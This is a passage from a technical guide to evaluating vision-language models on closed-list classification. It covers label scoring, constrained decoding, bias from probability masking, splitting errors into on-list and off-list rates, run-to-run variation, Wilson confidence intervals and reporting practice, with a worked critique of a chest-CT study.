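| LLaVA-1.5, ImageNet | 22.8 | not tested | 34.8 | 35.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5, Caltech101 | 47.1 | 62.1–70.5 | 77.8 | 65.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5, StanfordCars | 0.0 | 0.0–0.1 | 26.7 | 18.2 |
| BLIP2, ImageNet | 25.3 | not tested | 21.0 | 5.1 |
| BLIP2, StanfordCars | 0.0 | 2.1–2.7 | 48.8 | 1.2 |

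Scoring gained LLaVA-1.5 about 12 points on ImageNet over a prompt that had no list, because 1,000 names did not fit. The gain therefore combines the benefit of restricting the choice to ImageNet's names with any benefit scoring has over a written answer to a prompt that lists them. In the fairer comparison on Caltech101, the summed score beat a prompt with the list by 7 to 16 points, but the averaged score did no better than that prompt with the better of the two label orders.

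The choice of score can matter more than the choice of model. On StanfordCars, BLIP2 got 48.8 percent with the sum and 1.2 percent with the average, using the same token probabilities. Evaluators should choose the score on separate images and report which score they used.

The remedy in *Mitigating Label Length Bias* is to divide each label's geometric mean by the value the label gets for an input with no content, such as an empty string. Across eight text datasets, Llama 3.1's average F1 was 54.2 percent with the product, 54.7 with the geometric mean and 63.5 with the full remedy. Dividing the raw products instead, without adjusting for length, lowered average F1 to 15.4 because it penalised short labels far too heavily. The full remedy did worse than the product on the two datasets with only four or five labels.

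Scoring is also slow. Kisel and colleagues estimate that scoring 1,000 labels takes 1,000 times as long as letting the model write one answer. Storing the computation for the image and prompt, and reusing it for each label, should reduce that time considerably.

Scoring can be used to check how much the restriction matters for a given photograph. If the list is in the prompt, the probabilities of all the labels, including their end markers, add up to the probability that a freely sampled answer would be on the list. If the total is 0.95, the restriction hardly affects the result, but if it is 0.40, the model would more often have written something else.

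### Constrained decoding

To block every token that can't lead to a permitted label, constrained decoding usually stores the labels in a prefix tree, also called a trie, in which labels that begin alike share a path. Xu and Bouyarmane describe a fast version:

1. Insert each label into the tree letter by letter. "Suspension bridge" and "steel arch bridge" share the first letter and then separate.
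2. For every point in the tree, record which tokens could come next. A token qualifies if its letters follow a path from that point without running past the end of a label.
3. When the model is about to write a token, look up the record for the current point and set the score of every other token to minus infinity. Softmax then gives those tokens a probability of zero.
4. Pick a token, move along its path, and repeat. At the end of a label, allow the end marker. If the label also begins a longer one, as "desk" begins "desktop computer", allow the continuation too.

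If $A$ is the set of allowed tokens at one step, masking changes each token's probability from $p(t)$ to

$$p_{\text{masked}}(t) = \begin{cases} p(t)/Z & \text{if } t \in A \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \text{where } Z = \sum_{t \in A} p(t)$$

None of the four bridge labels from the first section starts with "Brook", so the mask blocks "Brooklyn bridge" at the first token. After "suspension", the model can only generate "bridge".

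The second step takes the most computation, because a vocabulary can contain more than 200,000 tokens. Xu and Bouyarmane use an algorithm that searches for all the tokens in a single pass through the tree. Preparing 1,000 labels for Qwen3-8B took 33 milliseconds, and each look-up took less than a microsecond. Their system handled 219 requests per second with the mask and 104 without it, because the masked model stopped at the end of a label instead of writing further text. Kisel's team preferred nearest-label mapping partly because it considered constrained decoding computationally demanding, but these speeds suggest that this is a reason to avoid scoring every label rather than a reason to avoid masking.

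Commercial interfaces may not accept a long list. According to Xu and Bouyarmane, who checked in early 2026, OpenAI allowed at most 1,000 values and Google's Gemini failed at about 120. ImageNet's 1,000 classes would just have fitted within OpenAI's limit.

### How masking changes the answer

For the albatross on the breakwater, a model might give these invented probabilities to four names, each a single token: "seagull" 0.60, "albatross" 0.20, "breakwater" 0.12 and "pelican" 0.08. Only "seagull" is off the list. Masking removes it and divides the remaining probabilities by their total, $Z = 0.40$, so "albatross" rises to 0.50, "breakwater" to 0.30 and "pelican" to 0.20.

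The model now answers "albatross", which is correct, although it assigned "seagull" three times the probability. Nearest-label mapping might well have produced the same label, but it would have kept "seagull" in the record. If "albatross" had also been missing from the list, the masked answer would have been "breakwater" with a probability of 0.60, and nothing in the output would have shown that the model had probably recognized a bird.

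**A misleading first token.** Now suppose the vocabulary splits "seagull" into "sea" and "gull", and the list also contains "seashore". The first token "sea" has probability 0.60. After it, "gull" has probability 0.95 and "shore" has 0.05. The other three names are still single tokens.

| Name | Model's own probability | Probability with the mask | Own probability as a share of the on-list total |
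|---|---|---|---|
| seagull (off-list) | 0.57 | 0 | – |
| albatross | **0.20** | 0.20 | **0.47** |
| breakwater | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| pelican | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| seashore | 0.03 | **0.60** | 0.07 |

The mask allows "sea" because "seashore" begins with it. A model that always takes the most probable token therefore writes "sea" and, because the mask blocks "gull", has to finish with "shore". It outputs the label to which it gave the lowest probability of the four, with an apparent probability of 0.60. The most probable permitted label was "albatross". An evaluator who saw only "seashore" might conclude that the model had labelled the background, when it would have named a bird without the mask.

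Ye, Jain and colleagues (2025) analyse this problem in *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models*. In their example, a shopper wants soccer shoes. The model starts with "soccer", but the shop's list has no "soccer shoes", so it recommends "soccer gloves" even though it gave "used soccer shoes" more than five times the probability. They prove that the distortion can grow without limit as the model's off-list probability approaches one. This is a worst case, not a prediction for a typical model, but it makes the off-list rate without a mask a useful warning. Masking could distort LLaVA-OneVision's answers far more than InternVL3.5's.

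Their remedy is to draw masked answers at random and reject some. The software multiplies an answer's $Z$ values from every step and keeps the answer with that probability. "Seashore" has $Z = 1$ at the first step and 0.05 at the second, so the software keeps it 5 percent of the time, and $0.60 \times 0.05$ equals its original probability of 0.03. The software always keeps "albatross". In this example, it would need an average of about 2.3 draws per accepted answer. Ye and colleagues tested the method on finding names in lists of millions of entries, where scoring every entry is impractical. With 1,000 labels, summed scores would also avoid the trap, though more slowly.

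### How much masking helps

If a model always takes the most probable token and its free answer is already a permitted label, masking does not change the answer, because the mask allows every token the model chose. Only off-list answers can change, which limits how much masking could add to the results of Kisel and colleagues, who did not try it. This limit assumes that masking turns every off-list answer into a valid label wherever the photograph has one.

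| Model | Accuracy, free answers (%) | With nearest-label mapping (%) | Upper limit with masking (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 72.4 | 72.6 | 73.2 |
| GPT-4o | 81.3 | 82.4 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 71.4 | 74.4 | 80.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 52.8 | 62.8 | 77.7 |

These accuracies use the corrected answer key. The limits are approximate for GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL, because both received ten images per request and changing one answer could affect the next. Masking could hardly change InternVL3.5's accuracy, but it could change LLaVA-OneVision's a great deal. Only an experiment would show how much of the 25-point range LLaVA-OneVision would gain.

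The best evidence on whether masking improves accuracy comes from text classification. Xu and Bouyarmane tested six models on four datasets with up to 150 labels, for 24 model-dataset pairs. Each model answered directly and after reasoning, with and without a mask. A masked version had the highest accuracy in 21 of the 24 pairs. At least 95 percent of unmasked answers were valid in only eight pairs.

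Masking raised accuracy most for weak models, but it also turned many of their invalid answers into wrong labels. On the banking questions, it raised Qwen3-1.7B's share of valid answers from 6.6 to 100 percent, but its accuracy rose only from 4.8 to 24.8 percent. Roughly four in five of the newly valid answers were therefore wrong labels from the list.

Masking also made some results worse. On CLINC150, a set of 150 kinds of user request, it lowered the accuracy of direct answers for three models:

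| Model | Without the mask (%) | With the mask (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.4 | 63.0 |
| Gemma3 12B | 87.6 | 83.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 79.7 | 77.0 |

Gemma3's loss is puzzling, because 99.6 percent of its unmasked answers were already valid. If those answers had matched the labels exactly, masking could have changed at most 0.4 percent of all the answers. Xu and Bouyarmane probably matched unmasked answers to labels loosely. For instance, an answer with a space where the label has an underscore could have counted as valid, but the mask would have blocked the space and pushed the model towards another label. Some of the loss could also be chance, since results varied by about two points between runs. It is safest to write the labels the way the model naturally writes them, and to check capitals, spaces and punctuation before turning on the mask.

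One of these losses is not visible in the 21-of-24 count. Masking lowered Qwen3-8B's score on CLINC150 by 9.4 points when the model answered directly, but this pairing of model and dataset still counts in favour of masking because the model scored 73.8 percent when it reasoned first and then answered with the mask. Reasoning and masking worked well together for this model on all four datasets. The software should mask only the final answer, not the reasoning.

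### What masking does to confidence

Masking can overstate confidence even when the answer is right. In the first albatross example, the model gave "albatross" a probability of 0.20, and masking raised it to 0.50. The higher figure is the probability of "albatross" given that one of the permitted labels is correct. It is appropriate if the right answer is certainly on the list, but too high if the photograph might show something else.

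In *The Silent Vote*, Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026) raise a further objection that applies even when the list is complete. Some of the discarded probability belongs to synonyms of the permitted labels, and one label may have more synonyms than another. Suppose a photograph shows a couch, the permitted labels are "couch" and "armchair", and the model gives "sofa" 0.50, "armchair" 0.15 and "couch" 0.10. Masking discards "sofa", so the model answers "armchair" with a confidence of 0.60, although most of its original probability was on names for a couch. Badhe and colleagues call this distortion renormalization bias.

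Their remedy, Semantic Softmax, counts the discarded words as partial votes for the labels that they resemble. It takes the 50 most probable tokens before masking and compares each token $v$ with each label $l$, using the vectors $E$ that the model itself assigns to them. The weight of the vote is

$$w(v, l) = \max\bigl(0,\; \cos(E_v, E_l) - \tau\bigr)$$

The threshold $\tau$, which they set at 0.8, excludes words that resemble the label only loosely. Each label's new probability is its share of all the weighted votes:

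$$P_{\text{sem}}(l) = \frac{\sum_v P(v)\, w(v, l)}{\sum_{l'} \sum_v P(v)\, w(v, l')}$$

In the couch example, each label has a similarity of 1 to itself and so a weight of 0.20. Suppose "sofa" has a similarity of 0.95 to "couch" and 0.84 to "armchair", which gives weights of 0.15 and 0.04, and no other pair passes the threshold. "Couch" gets $0.10 \times 0.20 + 0.50 \times 0.15 = 0.095$, and "armchair" gets $0.15 \times 0.20 + 0.50 \times 0.04 = 0.050$. The answer becomes "couch", with a confidence of 0.66.

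Badhe's team tested the remedy on two small text models by measuring calibration, which is how well confidence matches accuracy. On GoEmotions, a set of comments labelled with 28 emotions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy for Qwen-3-1.7B fell from 0.574 to 0.069. The labels improved much less, with F1 rising from 0.229 to 0.267. Most of the benefit therefore came from lower confidence in answers that were often wrong. The main results compare the remedy only with plain masking, so they don't show whether counting synonyms works better than lowering every confidence score.

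The method would need changes before it could handle most image labels. Badhe and colleagues tested only English labels of one token each, while "suspension bridge" has at least two. Like nearest-label mapping, the method could also count "seagull" as support for "albatross" and credit the model with a correct answer when it named the wrong bird. And the new probabilities still add up to one across the permitted labels. If the model's first choice is "camera lens" and no label resembles it closely, the result won't show that preference, just as under plain masking.

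The product of the $Z$ values, which Ye and colleagues use to reject answers, can reveal such cases. A low value means that the mask blocked much of what the model would otherwise have written. The product was 0.40 for "albatross" in the first example and 0.05 for "seashore" in the second. If the interface doesn't provide probabilities, an evaluator can run the same images once without the mask and keep both answers. If the answer for a photograph changes from "seagull" to "seashore", the evaluator can then see that masking turned an off-list answer into an on-list error.

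## Calculating and reporting the two error rates

When an image has a valid label, the model's answer must be correct, an on-list error or an off-list answer. A reader who knows the model's accuracy and its number of off-list answers can therefore find the number of on-list errors by subtraction.

### Splitting one accuracy figure

Let $n$ be the number of images with a valid label, $C$ the number of correct answers, $W$ the number of on-list errors and $O$ the number of off-list answers. Then

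$$n = C + W + O, \qquad \text{on-list error rate} = \frac{W}{n}, \qquad \text{off-list rate} = \frac{O}{n}$$

The off-list share of all errors is $O/(W+O)$.

Kisel and colleagues don't publish this split, but it follows from their figures. Their accuracy against the new labels covers 31,250 images and counts any answer to the 1,345 images without a valid label as correct. Those images add no errors, so the total number of errors is still 31,250 times the error rate. GPT-4o's accuracy with the full list was 81.29 percent, which gives

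$$W + O = 31{,}250 \times (1 - 0.8129) \approx 5{,}847$$

Of the 5,847 errors, 1,427 were off-list answers and the other 4,420 were on-list errors. Subtracting the errors from the 29,905 images with a valid label leaves 24,058 correct answers. The same steps give the split for the other models. The published accuracies have only two decimal places, so the calculated counts could be off by one or two.

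| Model | Correct | On-list errors | Off-list answers | On-list error rate (%) | Off-list rate (%) | Off-list share of errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 21,286 | 8,382 | 237 | 28.0 | 0.8 | 3 |
| Qwen3-VL | 20,964 | 5,976 | 2,965 | 20.0 | 9.9 | 33 |
| GPT-4o | 24,058 | 4,420 | 1,427 | 14.8 | 4.8 | 24 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 15,139 | 6,974 | 7,792 | 23.3 | 26.1 | 53 |

GPT-4o's published off-list total of 1,647 is easy to subtract by mistake, but it includes 220 answers to images without a valid label. Subtracting it from the 5,847 errors would give only 4,200 on-list errors and raise the off-list share from 24 to 28 percent.

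InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL have similar published accuracies, 72.4 and 71.4 percent, but they need different repairs. Even fixing every off-list answer would add only 0.8 points to InternVL3.5's accuracy. It has to choose better among the permitted labels, and its confusion matrix is the place to start. For Qwen3-VL, the easiest first step is to send one image per request, because batches of ten doubled its off-list answers in a smaller test. Masking or mapping can come after that.

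Qwen3-VL makes about 2,400 fewer on-list errors than InternVL3.5 in the table, but most of that advantage disappears when both models have to give a permitted label for every image. Nearest-label mapping turned 950 of Qwen3-VL's off-list answers into correct labels and the other 2,015 into wrong ones, which raises its on-list errors to 7,991, compared with about 8,570 for InternVL3.5. Qwen3-VL had avoided many on-list errors only by answering outside the list, so a low on-list error rate means little without the off-list rate.

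### How the answer key changes the split

Correcting the answer key can turn an on-list error into a correct answer, but an off-list answer stays wrong because it matches no permitted label. Corrections therefore tend to raise the off-list share of errors even though the model's answers haven't changed.

| Model | On-list errors, official labels | On-list errors, new labels | Off-list share, official labels (%) | Off-list share, new labels (%) |
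|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 | 10,935 | 8,382 | 2 | 3 |
| Qwen3-VL | 8,004 | 5,976 | 29 | 33 |
| GPT-4o | 6,041 | 4,420 | 21 | 24 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 9,324 | 6,974 | 47 | 53 |

With the official labels, most of LLaVA-OneVision's errors are on the list. With the new ones, most are off it.

GPT-4o's on-list errors fell by 1,621, but not all of those answers turned out to be right. GPT-4o gave on-list answers to 1,125 images without a valid label, and these no longer count as errors. Even if all 1,125 were errors under the official labels, the new key must accept at least 496 answers that the official labels counted as wrong. Off-list answers fell from 1,647 to 1,427 only because 220 of them were for images without a valid label.

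The results should list those images on a separate line, because no permitted label is right for them and the three-way split doesn't apply. Without the automatic credit for these images, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy falls from 52.8 to 50.6 percent and GPT-4o's from 81.3 to 80.4 percent. For GPT-4o, the line could read "1,345 images without a valid label: 1,125 on-list answers, 220 off-list answers".

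### What repeated runs measure

GPT-4o's off-list count varies between runs even when its temperature, the setting that controls randomness, is zero. Over 31 runs on the same 625 images, Kisel and colleagues found an average of 30.1, with a 95 percent confidence interval of plus or minus 1.1. This interval applies to the average of the 31 runs. The standard deviation of single runs is larger:

$$s = \frac{1.11 \times \sqrt{31}}{2.04} \approx 3.0$$

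Here 2.04 is the multiplier for a 95 percent interval based on 31 measurements. About 95 percent of single runs should therefore give between 24 and 36 off-list answers. An earlier run in the same study gave 23, which could be due to chance or to a small difference in the set-up.

The three open models the team tested for repeatability gave identical results every time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes most variation at temperature zero to the load on the server. A server processes requests from many users together, and the number of requests can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can produce slightly different scores, which can change the answer if two tokens are nearly tied.

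*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this kind of variation matters most for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and hardly at all near 0 or 1. That study mainly concerned temperatures above zero, but it suggests looking for images where two labels have similar probabilities. A photograph that gets "suspension bridge" in one run and "Brooklyn bridge" in the next is probably one of these. Running a few hundred images two or three times would find many such cases.

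Repeated runs on the same images can't show how the result would change with other images. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls variation between runs prediction noise and variation from the choice of questions data noise. Their variances add up:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{data variance} + \text{prediction variance}$$

If the images are independent, the total variance of GPT-4o's off-list count is roughly $625 \times 0.048 \times 0.952 \approx 28.7$. The repeated runs account for about $3.0^2$, or 9, which leaves nearly 20 for the choice of images. The interval of plus or minus 1.1 therefore omits the larger part of the uncertainty. It corresponds to an off-list rate of 4.6 to 5.0 percent, which excludes GPT-4o's rate of 5.3 percent on all 31,250 images.

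An evaluator also cannot treat 31 runs of 625 images as 19,375 separate images. *Establishing best practices in large language model research* reanalysed a medical study that had treated repeated prompts as independent. When the reanalysis accounted for the correlation between those prompts, the effective sample size fell more than a hundredfold and the study's results were no longer statistically significant.

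### A confidence interval for a small rate

The usual 95 percent interval for a rate $p$ measured on $n$ images is $p \pm 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. It works badly when the rate is close to zero, as off-list rates often are. If a model gives no off-list answers, the formula returns an interval from zero to zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never gives one. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead. In their simulations with 100 questions, the usual 95 percent interval contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time.

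Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, gives the Wilson interval as

$$\frac{np + \frac{1}{2}z^2}{n + z^2} \;\pm\; z\,\frac{\sqrt{np(1-p) + \frac{1}{4}z^2}}{n + z^2}$$

For a 95 percent interval, $z = 1.96$ and $z^2 \approx 3.84$. The formula in effect adds about four images to the sample, half of them with off-list answers, so the interval's width is never zero.

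InternVL3.5 gave 6 off-list answers for 625 images, a rate of 0.96 percent. The centre of its Wilson interval is $(6 + 1.92)/628.84$, or 1.26 percent. The half-width is $1.96 \times \sqrt{5.94 + 0.96}/628.84$, or 0.82 points. The interval runs from 0.44 to 2.08 percent.

| Off-list answers | Images | Usual interval (%) | Wilson interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 625 | 0.20–1.72 | 0.44–2.08 |
| 0 | 625 | 0–0 | 0–0.6 |
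| 0 | 50 | 0–0 | 0–7.1 |

The last row matters for small medical tests. According to *Analyzing evaluation methods for large language models in the medical field*, the most common test size among the studies it reviewed was 50 questions or fewer, and about 70 percent of the studies did not repeat their measurements. A model that chooses a label from the list on all 50 questions could still have a true off-list rate of 7 percent.

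**Images that aren't independent.** These intervals assume that each image is a separate piece of evidence. If a model calls one lens cap "camera lens", it will probably do the same for others, so 50 photographs of lens caps tell an evaluator less than 50 photographs of different things. Anglin corrects for this with the design effect, the factor by which grouping increases the variance:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + \rho(B - 1)$$

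$B$ is the number of images per class, and $\rho$ is the share of the variance that lies between classes. Kisel's main test has 50 images per class. If $\rho$ were 0.1, a hypothetical value, the design effect would be 5.9, and the 31,250 images would carry as much information as about 5,300 independent ones. The interval for InternVL3.5's overall off-list rate of 0.87 percent would widen from 0.77–0.98 to 0.65–1.15 percent.

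This correction is for conclusions about classes outside the test. Someone who will only use the same 1,000 labels, with plenty of images for each, doesn't need it. But images that share a request also influence one another, so grouping by request matters for any list of labels.

**Comparing two models.** When two models see the same images, the evaluator should compare their answers image by image, because the same images tend to be hard for both. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends reporting the standard errors of these paired differences. In Wang's example of a 164-question coding test, a difference between two models has to reach 11 points to be statistically significant if the analyst ignores the pairing. Pairing lowers this threshold to 8 points, and combining it with averaging over several runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

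Kisel's published totals don't allow a paired comparison of InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL. If we treat their results as separate samples, the models differ in accuracy by 1.0 point, with a margin of error of 0.7, and in off-list rate over all the images by 9.7 points, with a margin of about 0.4. Even if grouping widened both margins considerably, the difference in off-list rates would remain clear, but the difference in accuracy might not.

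### What to report

Medical imaging already has reporting checklists for AI studies. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* notes that they don't fully suit language models, partly because these can give different answers to the same input. A report on a closed-list test should state at least:

- the model version, the full prompt and label list, the temperature, the number of images per request, and any masking
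- the source of the answer key, any labels treated as equivalent, and the number of images without a valid label
- the rule for matching answers to labels
- the numbers of correct answers, on-list errors and off-list answers before any mapping, with abstentions counted separately
- the on-list and off-list counts for images without a valid label
- accuracy after mapping, if the evaluator used it, as a second figure
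- the number of runs, and a confidence interval that allows for the choice of images
- what "hallucination" means, if the word appears, and who compared the answers with the images

### Applying the list to a medical study

Das, Sakib and Ahmed (2025), in *Trustworthy Medical Imaging with Large Language Models*, asked three open models whether chest CT images were normal or showed lung cancer. They tested each model with and without a few labelled example images.

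| Model | Accuracy, no examples (%) | Accuracy, with examples (%) | F1, no examples | F1, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 60.0 | 65.5 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Qwen | 51.5 | 57.0 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| LLaVA | 50.0 | 55.0 | 0.40 | 0.53 |

Das and colleagues define hallucinations as confident but incorrect outputs. But they didn't measure confidence in this experiment, and they call both false alarms and missed cancers hallucinations, so the word means the same as "error" here. *Sparse Spectral LoRA* (2026), which presents a medical model called MedQwen, similarly treats lower accuracy on closed-ended questions as a higher hallucination rate.

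The CT results also lack the number of images, a count of off-list answers or refusals, and confidence intervals. Qwen's F1 score without examples is 0.37 in the results table but 0.06 in the discussion.

Some of the missing information can be worked out. All six accuracies are multiples of 0.5 percent, which suggests 200 images. If half showed cancer, both of Qwen's F1 scores can be right, with 0.06 as the score for cancer alone and 0.37 as the average over the two classes. Only one set of correct answers fits those numbers:

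| What the image shows | Answered "cancer" | Answered "normal" | Off-list or refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 3 | 90–97 | 0–7 |
| Normal | 0 | 100 | 0 |

On this reconstruction, Qwen answered "normal" for at least 190 of the 200 images, and nearly all its wrong answers were labels on the list. Das and colleagues call these errors "hallucinated absences", but the scores can't show whether Qwen failed to detect the tumours or favours the word "normal" whatever the image. Repeating the question with a blank image and with an unrelated one would help to distinguish these explanations.

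With 200 images, the 95 percent interval for Gemma's accuracy without examples runs from 53 to 67 percent. Adding examples raised its accuracy by 5.5 points, but the margin of error on that gain is about 9.5 points if the two results are treated as separate samples. Comparing the answers image by image would probably reduce the margin to about 7 points, which is still larger than the gain, so the improvement could be due to chance.

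Das and colleagues published confusion matrices for a separate experiment on chest X-rays. The same kind of table for the CT images, with an extra column for off-list answers and refusals, would have given the number of images and both error rates.
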